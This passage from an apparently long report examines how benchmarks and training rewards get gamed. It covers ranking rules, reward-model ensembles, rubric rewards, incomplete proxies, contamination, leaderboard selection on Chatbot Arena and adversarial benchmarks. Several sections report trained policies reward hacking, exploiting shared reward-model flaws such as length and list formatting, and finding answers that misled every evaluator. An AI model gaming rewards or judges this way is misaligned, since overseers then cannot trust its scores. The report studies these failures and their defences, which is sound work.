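A developer gaming a mean score does best to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. If a model averages five points less than the leader across 57 datasets, it needs 57 × 5 = 285 more points, and raising its scores on six datasets from 50% to 100% would add 300. With a median, the developer has to lift enough scores above the highest rival median. Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if it matches or beats the other on at least half the datasets, so training on half of them, rounded up, is always enough. Under mean win rate, a large gain on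 one dataset counts only for the number of models overtaken there, and the developer must close the gap with every rival.

The two test cases were MMLU (22 models and 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks). The table gives the number of datasets needed for the median model.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
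| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest to rig by this measure, so HELM's change to mean scores solved one problem but made the ranking somewhat easier to game. The difference between the rules is less clear for models near the top. These matter most because, unlike the median model, they are close to first place, and their developers have more to gain from cheating. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could lead under the mean score by training on at most five subjects, and one of the three was already in first place. Under mean win rate or pairwise majority, only the existing leader met that limit. On BIG-Bench Hard, the proportions were 0.98% under the mean score, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Mean win rate thus did no better than pairwise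 majority among the strongest models, although the uncertainty ranges for their BIG-Bench Hard figures overlap.

The assumptions mostly favor the cheating developer, since leaked data may raise scores only partly and may damage performance elsewhere. One assumption works against the developer, since training on one subject might also improve related subjects, and then fewer datasets would be enough.

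The number of datasets is also a poor measure of the effort needed to game a benchmark when the datasets are released together. The 57 MMLU subjects belong to one public benchmark, so a developer willing to train on 16 of them could probably train on 45 with little extra effort. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes models deliberately built to cheat, whose training data included the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. No ranking rule helps if a model has memorized every dataset. A rule such as mean win rate is more useful against narrow gaming, and it may make broad gaming easier to detect because the developer must train on more of the test.

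### Ensembles of reward models

In RLHF, the closest counterpart to a multi-metric benchmark is an ensemble of reward models, where the policy (the model in training) is trained against their combined scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' setup, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

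They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

reward = mean − λ × variance,

where λ determines the size of the penalty. Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The mean is 3, so the answer beats a rival to which all five give 2.5. The lowest score is 2, and with λ = 0.5 the penalized mean is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Under either of these conservative rules the rival wins, as it should.

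With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither conservative rule led to overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. When the researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented overoptimization without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

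Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from human raters in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on validation data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Similar accuracy on validation data was therefore a poor predictor of how the reward models would behave under optimization.

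This disagreement makes an ensemble useful, and reward models with different pretraining disagreed more. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining reached 90%. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles whose members all start from the same pretrained model, which take less compute to train.

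Even the more diverse ensembles had weaknesses that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%, although raters had not preferred lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from them. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement could prevent them.

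Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases near their training data and poorly for cases far from it. Optimizing the policy pushes it toward those distant cases, where every member can wrongly extrapolate the same pattern. This enlarges the shared part of the error in the earlier arithmetic. Ensembles therefore help with regressional Goodhart and with extremal failures in which the members err differently, but not when they all err alike.

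The same problem can affect the model used to judge an experiment's results. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model that was not trained on it. They found more reward hacking with the language model. Coste and colleagues' gold model may also understate reward hacking, since it both supplied the labels for the reward models and graded the outcome.

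Ensembles of language-model judges have the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from several evaluator models instead of correct answers. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as had happened with one evaluator. The trained model had apparently found answers that misled all the evaluators.

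Ensembles also take more compute, because developers have to train and run several reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive substitute that uses one. For each answer, the method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse whether training encourages or discourages that answer. Answers that a tiny change would reverse get less weight in training. In most of the paper's settings, with a gold model as judge, this method had a higher win rate than the alternatives tested, including an ensemble with a disagreement penalty. It still relies on the reward model's own internal features, so there is no clear reason to expect it to catch a confident error such as a strong preference for length.

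### Rewards with many criteria

Another way to use several metrics in training is a rubric, a checklist of written criteria that a judge, usually a language model, applies one by one. Rubrics have become a common way to reward work that has no single correct answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of the positive weights, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, which reduce the reward.

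Combining the criteria into one weighted score brings back the problem of compensation, in which meeting minor criteria makes up for failing a vital one. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give weight 3 to "tells the patient to call an ambulance" and weight 1 to each of four minor criteria. An answer that meets only the vital criterion would score 3/7 (about 0.43), while one that meets only the four minor criteria would score 4/7 (about 0.57), so a policy trained on this reward would learn to prefer the second answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies such compensation as a form of reward hacking. One alternative is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

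Judges can also give undeserved credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications earn a high score on a criterion even though the required content is missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce this by using programs to check whatever they can, and by showing the judge only the material it needs for each criterion.

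More reliable judging doesn't correct a flawed rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judge models, which applied the rubric more reliably, to compare a trained model with its starting point. The trained model won when the judges followed the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers as a whole. The rubric had rewarded complete, explicit coverage more than it penalized wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance. It was a poor measure of quality, just as predicted cost was a poor measure of medical need.

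*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric rewards rise and then decay on unfamiliar tasks, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. It leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. This makes a flaw in a single criterion less rewarding to exploit, but it cannot add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins, and presents this as an addition to methods such as dropout.

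### What happens to whatever the metrics leave out

Adding criteria helps less if a few omissions are enough to cause serious harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that this can happen in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy omits at least one. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

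"Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows that if optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the score, so the optimization would not have settled.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, optimizing it at first raises utility, which can reach 20 when all four attributes are at 5. Beyond that point, the proxy continues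 to rise while utility falls. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which leaves utility at about 14.1, lower than at the start.

In this example, using more metrics helps. Fully optimizing one attribute gives a utility of 10, two give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20. A proxy with three of the four attributes would still leave the person better off than at the start.

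Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimizing any incomplete proxy, however many attributes it includes, can eventually make the person arbitrarily worse off. The theorem requires that a large enough change in any direction be impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. It also requires that some missing attribute be able to fall far enough to do unlimited damage. The damage is limited in the recommendation example because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources under its sum-of-squares limit instead of freeing them.

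A missing metric is most dangerous when those assumptions hold. The shared limit on resources is plausible for a website with fixed screen space or a summary of limited length. It's less plausible for a language model's abilities, which may improve together. The strong correlation between accuracy, robustness and fairness in HELM fits that possibility, though a correlation across finished models doesn't show what would happen if a developer optimized only one of the three. On HellaSwag, however, HELM found that higher accuracy went with worse calibration, which is the kind of conflict the theorem requires.

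The damage also depends on how far the optimization goes. The theorem describes an optimizer that pushes the proxy to its limit, but a real training run may stop while the person is still gaining. If an attribute missing from the proxy has a tolerable minimum, the damage is limited. The factual summaries that lost their numbers fit the general pattern, because the reward didn't count informativeness and leaving out a number is an easy way to avoid an error. The summaries became less useful, but the loss was bounded.

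Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The optimizer could hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Or a person could revise the proxy as conditions change, always including the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the recommendation example, this would mean adding diversity and well-being to the proxy before they fell too low. They prove that revising the proxy this way can guarantee improvement if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. If the optimizer might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

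*MetaRubric* applies a limited version of this idea to rubrics. It uses the policy's errors to revise and reweight the criteria while keeping the original requirements. This can add detail to what the first rubric was meant to capture, but it is less likely to help when the rubric's designers never considered a quality at all.

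## Hidden and regularly renewed test sets

A benchmark can lose value as people use it, even if it covers every quality its designers care about. One cause is contamination, in which test items or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. Another is selection, in which a developer tests many versions of a model and reports only the best score. Hiding the items helps against contamination, but a developer can still benefit from selection without seeing them.

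### Contamination

Test questions on the public web can end up in training data verbatim, or as translations, paraphrases and worked solutions. Developers can search their data for exact matches, but this misses reworded questions, and outsiders usually can't inspect the data. Researchers can instead write new questions of the same kind and check whether models score lower on them.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems similar in difficulty to those in GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored only slightly lower. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorized them. This kind of contamination is causal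 Goodhart, or adversarial Goodhart if a developer does it on purpose.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one and publishes the highest score. Each measured score is the true score plus an error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, the highest score exceeds the true one by an expected

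σ × ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54σ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x. The factor of 10 is there because any of the ten variants could score highest, and the ninth power is there because the other nine must all score lower.

On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points. The best of ten such models would score about 72.2% on average, 2.2 points too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.56 standard errors with two to 2.0 with 27 and 2.5 with 100. It is smaller if the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves the excess.

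This is regressional Goodhart, and a fresh set of questions would bring the average score back to 70%. A competitor who uses each score to plan the next submission can inflate the score further. On a yes-or-no test with 10,000 hidden answers, the best of 1,000 sets of random guesses would score about 51.6%. But if the competitor took a majority vote of the roughly 500 sets that scored above 50%, the combined answers would score about 57% on that test and about 50% on a new one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack, which requires only the scores and no leaked answers.

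### Rationing feedback

The simplest defense is to use the hidden items only once. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on one part of the hidden data during a contest and bases the final ranking on another part. Fitting a model to the quirks of the first part doesn't help in the final ranking.

Organizers who want to give feedback throughout a contest can limit how much they reveal each time. In Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, the organizers first choose a step size, such as one percentage point. If a new submission beats the best reported score by more than one step, they report its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, they repeat the previous best reported score.

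In the guessing example, the standard error is half a point. After a first reported score of 50%, another random guess has to exceed 51% to get any response, and about one in 44 will. The next response requires more than 52%, which about one guess in 30,000 achieves. The competitor therefore learns almost nothing from a thousand submissions, and the attack fails. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test items, the error in the leading score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even a huge number of submissions does limited harm. However, a competitor who really improves by half a point gets no credit for it.

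*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst check many findings against the same held-out data. Thresholdout calculates each figure on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise. Each noisy answer uses up part of a budget, and once the budget is gone, the analyst needs new held-out data. Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with random labels, where no classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy. Repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a useless classifier look better than chance, while Thresholdout kept its reported accuracy near 50%.

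Both methods require someone to control all access to the test data. Competition organizers can do this, but language-model developers can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like. Limiting feedback works only if the organizers also keep the test items, or at least the answers, private.

### Replacing the questions

Organizers can also replace questions before developers have had much time to learn them. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from contest sites and records when each one appeared, so researchers can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. Some of the DeepSeek models that Jain and colleagues tested did much worse on recent problems than on older ones, a sign of contamination. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent sources such as mathematics competitions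 and news articles. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of its questions each month.

Current rankings combine renewal with secrecy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and merges the results into an Intelligence Index, announced in September 2026 that private held-out tests would make up 40% of the index, twice their previous share. It said this would make the index harder for AI labs to game. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test whose scores no longer distinguished the best models. The company keeps only the solutions private for one of its tests, which is weaker protection because a developer with the questions can work out the answers.

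Renewing a test set makes scores harder to compare over time. A new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so organizers have to re-test earlier models to separate progress from a change in the questions. Artificial Analysis delayed updating its index to keep it stable during several major model launches.

### Re-testing ImageNet

The arithmetic above suggests that scores on a test used heavily for years should badly overstate how well models do on new data. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was a good case to check because computer-vision researchers had compared models on the same images for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect new test images. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. On new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark,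 scores fell by 3 to 15 points.

The models' ranking stayed almost the same on the new images, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. If selection had caused the drop, the gains of later models should have shrunk or vanished on the new images, since those models came from the longest search. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

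Part of the difficulty came from the re-test itself. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old by how often crowd workers agreed with a label, but few workers saw each image, so this frequency was a noisy measure. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows that choosing images this way selected partly for error, a case of regressional Goodhart, and made the new images harder than they appeared. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

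The size of the test explains part of ImageNet's resilience. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compares interim and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also finds little sign of serious overfitting. Selection among honest submissions therefore seems to do less damage than researchers had feared, at least on large tests. These results provide little evidence about contamination, since image classifiers of that period learned from a separate training set rather than from data scraped indiscriminately from the web.

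### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, constantly gets new prompts from visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Developers can't memorize prompts that nobody has written yet, but they can enter many variants of a model and publish the score of only one.

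In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues looked for such private tests between January and March 2025. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. They found ten from Google and none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish these variants' scores. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the study grew out of that experience.

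"The Leaderboard Illusion" had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena, so it reports a test using Cohere's models instead. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The scores had margins of error of roughly 21 points. If those margins come from 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the highest score among ten identical copies would be about 17 points above the model's true score on average.

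The operators estimate the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal variants should exceed the true score by about 2.25 standard errors, so their estimate implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for a model with more votes. The two sides' numbers are therefore compatible, and the bias is real but modest. An 11-point lead raises the expected win rate from 50% to 51.6%, which can still change the order at the top, where leads may be tiny. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 votes, though they deliberately chose the most influential votes.

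A simulation by Singh and colleagues gives much larger figures, but these deserve little weight. In one place their paper puts the gain at about 100 points with ten variants, and in another at about 50 with twenty. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. If the variants differ in true quality, part of the winner's advantage is real. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, half of it is real when true scores vary as much as the errors do.

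The operators consider helping developers find their best model one of the leaderboard's purposes. Whether a real gain on Arena is an improvement depends on what visitors' votes measure. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta entered a version that the operators, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would have measured that preference more precisely, but couldn't have shown how good the model available for download was.

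Private tests also give developers prompts to train on, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues found that entering three variants instead of one raised their share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain with human voters. The experiment still suggests that renewal has a limit, because new prompts resemble old ones and a developer can train for the kind of prompts visitors send without knowing the exact prompts in advance.

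### What changed on the leaderboard

The operators dispute that they favored large companies. They say their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and let any developer enter several variants, and that they had tested more unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 than for OpenAI or xAI. They also promised changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, adopts some but not all of the critics' recommendations.

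| Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private results and may withdraw a variant early |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more exposure for new and leading models |
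| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

The list of retired models addresses a complaint from Singh and colleagues, who had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list named only 47. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the public list dates from June 2025. Under an earlier version of the policy, higher-scoring models appeared in more pairings.

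Arena's main protection against selection is now to mark the score of a model that was privately tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. How well this works depends on whether the earlier votes still count. Suppose the first 2,000 votes overstate a score by 17 points. The expected excess falls to about 8.5 points if the organizers add 2,000 new votes and average them all, and to zero if they count only the new votes. A developer that wants its model on the leaderboard before official release must also confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

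Private testing itself has remained common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

### What secrecy costs

Hidden and renewed tests use strategies that Manheim discusses for institutions in general in *Building less-flawed metrics*. People can't game a metric they don't know, and if they understand the goal, they may work toward it instead. But over time they infer what the evaluators measure from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as schools do when they write new exams each year.

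Secret test sets also require trust in the people who run them. A developer with a poor score can't check whether the questions were fair, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Manheim adds that a secret metric creates a new weakness if participants can induce the people who run it to cheat. Arena, for example, earns money from companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced that it sells evaluations to AI labs and works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. This is a good reason for outside audits, though it isn't evidence of favoritism. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, which allows some auditing.

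Randomization gives participants less to exploit without hiding the rules. An organizer with 10,000 questions could draw 500 at random for each round, so a developer who had obtained 500 of the questions would expect only 25 of them to appear in a given round. Organizers can also randomize the weights given to different metrics. Manheim warns that random weights fit the goal less well than chosen ones, and that participants may feel the result was decided by luck. Using the same draw for every model is fairer, though the draw may still favor one model by chance.

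In post hoc specification, organizers choose the metric after participants have finished their work. LiveCodeBench does something similar by testing finished models on problems published later. Artificial Analysis also changed the makeup of its index after developers had built the models it covers. Nobody can train for a test that doesn't exist yet, but organizers who already know the results could pick the mix that favors a particular model. Manheim suggests telling participants the procedure in advance, limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting parts of a known set, and leaving the decision to an uninvolved third party. Organizers could also remove their own discretion by committing beforehand to a random draw. Under any of these arrangements, participants wait longer for feedback.

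### What hiding a test cannot fix

A new question can measure the goal as poorly as the one it replaces. The AIME has new problems every year, but they still use convenient numbers. Keeping questions secret can also make errors last longer, because fewer people see them. People could find faults in widely used benchmarks because the questions were public, and a review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that between 2% and 42% of those questions were invalid, with GSM8K the worst.

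Readers may protect themselves by relying less on the scores. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer-science researchers and report that all of them distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. But a chart in the paper shows only six with this attitude, and five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so some may have formed their views during the interview. One participant described rankings as a way to narrow the search for a model, and someone who uses them this way loses little if a score is a few points too high.

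Distrust doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure on developers and researchers to score well. All three participants who work in natural language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the leading models. All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes over fixed tests, but five said the votes might be manipulated.

Some participants also chose models by testing them on their own data. One described trying everything on a validation set and taking whichever model did best. A private test like this is hard for a model developer to game and can match the researcher's task better than a general benchmark. The chosen model's score is still likely to be somewhat too high, for the same reason as with the ten variants.

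### Keeping a check out of training

Manheim also distinguishes measuring people from rewarding them for the result. A manager could give employees less reason to distort performance figures by using them to decide who needs a mentor, but not to set bonuses. Alignment researchers rely on the same separation when they keep one measure out of training. Gao and colleagues, for example, optimized the smaller reward models' scores and used the gold model's scores to see when optimization had gone too far. The separation was incomplete because the gold model had also labelled the smaller models' training data.

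A check's errors also need to differ from those of the metric being optimized, as with the separately trained judge that Eisenstein and colleagues used. If a held-out judge favored long answers as the reward does, it would give high scores to the padding that training had produced. Similarly, a hidden benchmark that shares a flaw with the public one would not reveal that a model had exploited that flaw.

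Developers can also make a check less reliable without adding it to the reward. If they train ten equally good models and keep the one that does best on the check, its score will be too high by up to 1.54 standard errors on average. If they change the training after each result, they act more like the competitor who learns from every submission. Following the Ladder and Thresholdout, they could use the check rarely, report only large differences and set a budget for its use. When the budget runs out, a benchmark organizer can write new questions, but an alignment researcher may need a new judge, and one trained on the same human comparisons is likely to repeat the old one's mistakes.

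## Adversarial benchmarks and adversarial training

A new test set made the same way as the old one contains mostly the same kinds of questions, so it rarely reveals uncommon failures. If a model fails on one question in 10,000, a new sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Adversarial methods look for failures directly. Someone searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong, and researchers add those inputs to the data, train a new model, and repeat the process.

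Benchmark builders run this loop to get a test that stays difficult as models improve, while alignment researchers run it to get a model that no longer fails. One set of examples can't serve both purposes, because a model trained on particular failures may pass a test on those cases without handling similar ones any better.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of such problems that crowdworkers wrote over three rounds. Each worker received a passage and one of the three labels, then tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that the current model would misclassify. After each round, the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set.

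The target in the first round was BERT-Large, a language model trained on two earlier NLI datasets. Later rounds were harder and more complex. Models trained on the new examples achieved the best results at the time on several popular NLI benchmarks, so the examples were useful for training as well as testing.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public web platform. Workers looked for examples that a model would misclassify but another person would not. The platform began with four English-language tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, reported 5,595 crowdworkers, 38 rounds of data collection and 559,229 examples. They also reduced the work of setting up a new task from months of coding to writing a short configuration file.

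Workers who succeed by fooling one model have a reason to concentrate on that model's specific weaknesses. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that they will try many kinds of reasoning at first and then converge on whatever is hardest for that model. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in 2021 that the resulting data could fill up with idiosyncratic examples and omit easier cases that any competent model must handle. Other researchers' experiments have shown that adversarial data collection does not necessarily improve a model's performance or robustness.

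A test built from one model's failures is a poor way to compare that model with others. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of ordinary questions, and their failures are independent. On a test made only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although they are equally accurate on ordinary questions. Building the test from several models' failures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if those models share weaknesses that a newer model lacks.

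### Why three rounds may be enough

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether the loop keeps producing better models as the rounds continue. They study classification, where every case has one correct label. Write D for the distribution of all the cases that matter, and D₀ for the data that ordinary collection provides. In each round t, model builders receive a training distribution Dₜ and return a model hₜ that is wrong on at most a share ε of it. Annotators then supply Eₜ, the distribution of cases from D that hₜ gets wrong. The next training distribution mixes the original data with all the errors so far, in equal parts:

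Dₜ₊₁ = mix(D₀, E₀, E₁, …, Eₜ).

Finally, the models decide each case by majority vote. The aim is an error well below ε, because a model that is 95% accurate on D may do badly in practice if real use concentrates on the 5% it gets wrong.

If the builders could always reach zero error, each new model would be right on all the cases that earlier models got wrong. No two models would make the same mistake, so a majority vote of three models would always be right.

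With an imperfect builder, models can repeat some mistakes, but only a few. Suppose the original data matches D. The first model is wrong on at most ε of all cases, and these errors make up half of the second model's training distribution. Because the second model's error on that whole distribution is at most ε, it can be wrong on at most 2ε of the first model's errors. The two models are therefore wrong together on at most

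ε × 2ε = 2ε²

of all cases. The third model's training distribution has three equal parts, so it can be wrong on at most 3ε of either earlier model's errors. The majority is wrong only where at least two models are wrong. Each such overlap is a small share of a small share, so the total is again of order ε². Carrying the constants through this argument gives at most 6ε².

The result weakens if ordinary data collection misses part of D. Shirali and colleagues add a term of order ε × d, where d measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the starting data and D. If ε is 0.1 and d is 0.3, this term alone is about 3%, ignoring constants.

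Adding rounds does not always help. Shirali and colleagues prove that with three or more rounds, however the data and votes are weighted, there are problems where every model meets its target error rate of ε but the models' combined vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases. They attribute this to a form of forgetting. By the tenth round, each part of an equal mixture is a tenth of the data. If ε is 0.1, a model can then be wrong on every case in one part and still meet its target, so it can lose everything the builders gained by adding that part.

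The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't rule out a series of models that keeps improving. To see how often the problem arises, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop with small models on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and the NLI dataset SNLI. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. They then trained one classifier after another, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones had missed. Across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the classifiers' majority vote levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, continuing a run made little difference, whether it had started well or badly.

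### Label noise and a larger design

Errors in the labels make the loop worse. Suppose 20% of cases have random yes-or-no labels. Any model will disagree with about half of these labels, which is 10% of all cases. If the model also gets another 2% of all cases wrong where the label is correct, then 10 of every 12 apparent errors that annotators collect are randomly labelled cases. Mixing these apparent errors equally with the original data raises the randomly labelled share of the training data from 20% to about 52%. Shirali and colleagues prove that randomly labelled cases can take up a substantial share of the data in this way, and warn that the models may then perform badly on everything else.

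Annotators choose cases where the model disagrees with the label, so they select partly for error in the label, which is regressional Goodhart. Dynabench requires a second person to agree with the label, which should remove many simple mistakes. It may also remove cases where people have good reasons to disagree, and these are often the cases that matter when a system affects several communities.

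A more elaborate design can reduce error below the ε² limit. Organizers run the three-round loop and treat the majority vote as a single model. They collect that combined model's errors, mix them with the original data, and start another three-round loop from the mixture. After a third loop, they take a majority vote of the three combined models. The first combined model is wrong on a share of cases of order ε². The second is wrong on at most a share of order ε of those cases, so the errors they have in common are of order ε³.

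With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, a single model has an error of 10%, the three-round loop 1%, and the larger design 0.1%. With the constants included, the argument above guarantees only that three rounds reduce the error to 6%, and it guarantees no improvement if ε is above 1/6. The larger design also needs nine consecutive rounds of annotation, because teams working separately might find the same weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real study with more than 20 rounds and doubted that a deeper version would be practical.

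Several assumptions limit what this theory implies for large language models:

- Every case has one right answer, and some available model gets all of them right. Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, and three essays cannot be combined by majority vote.
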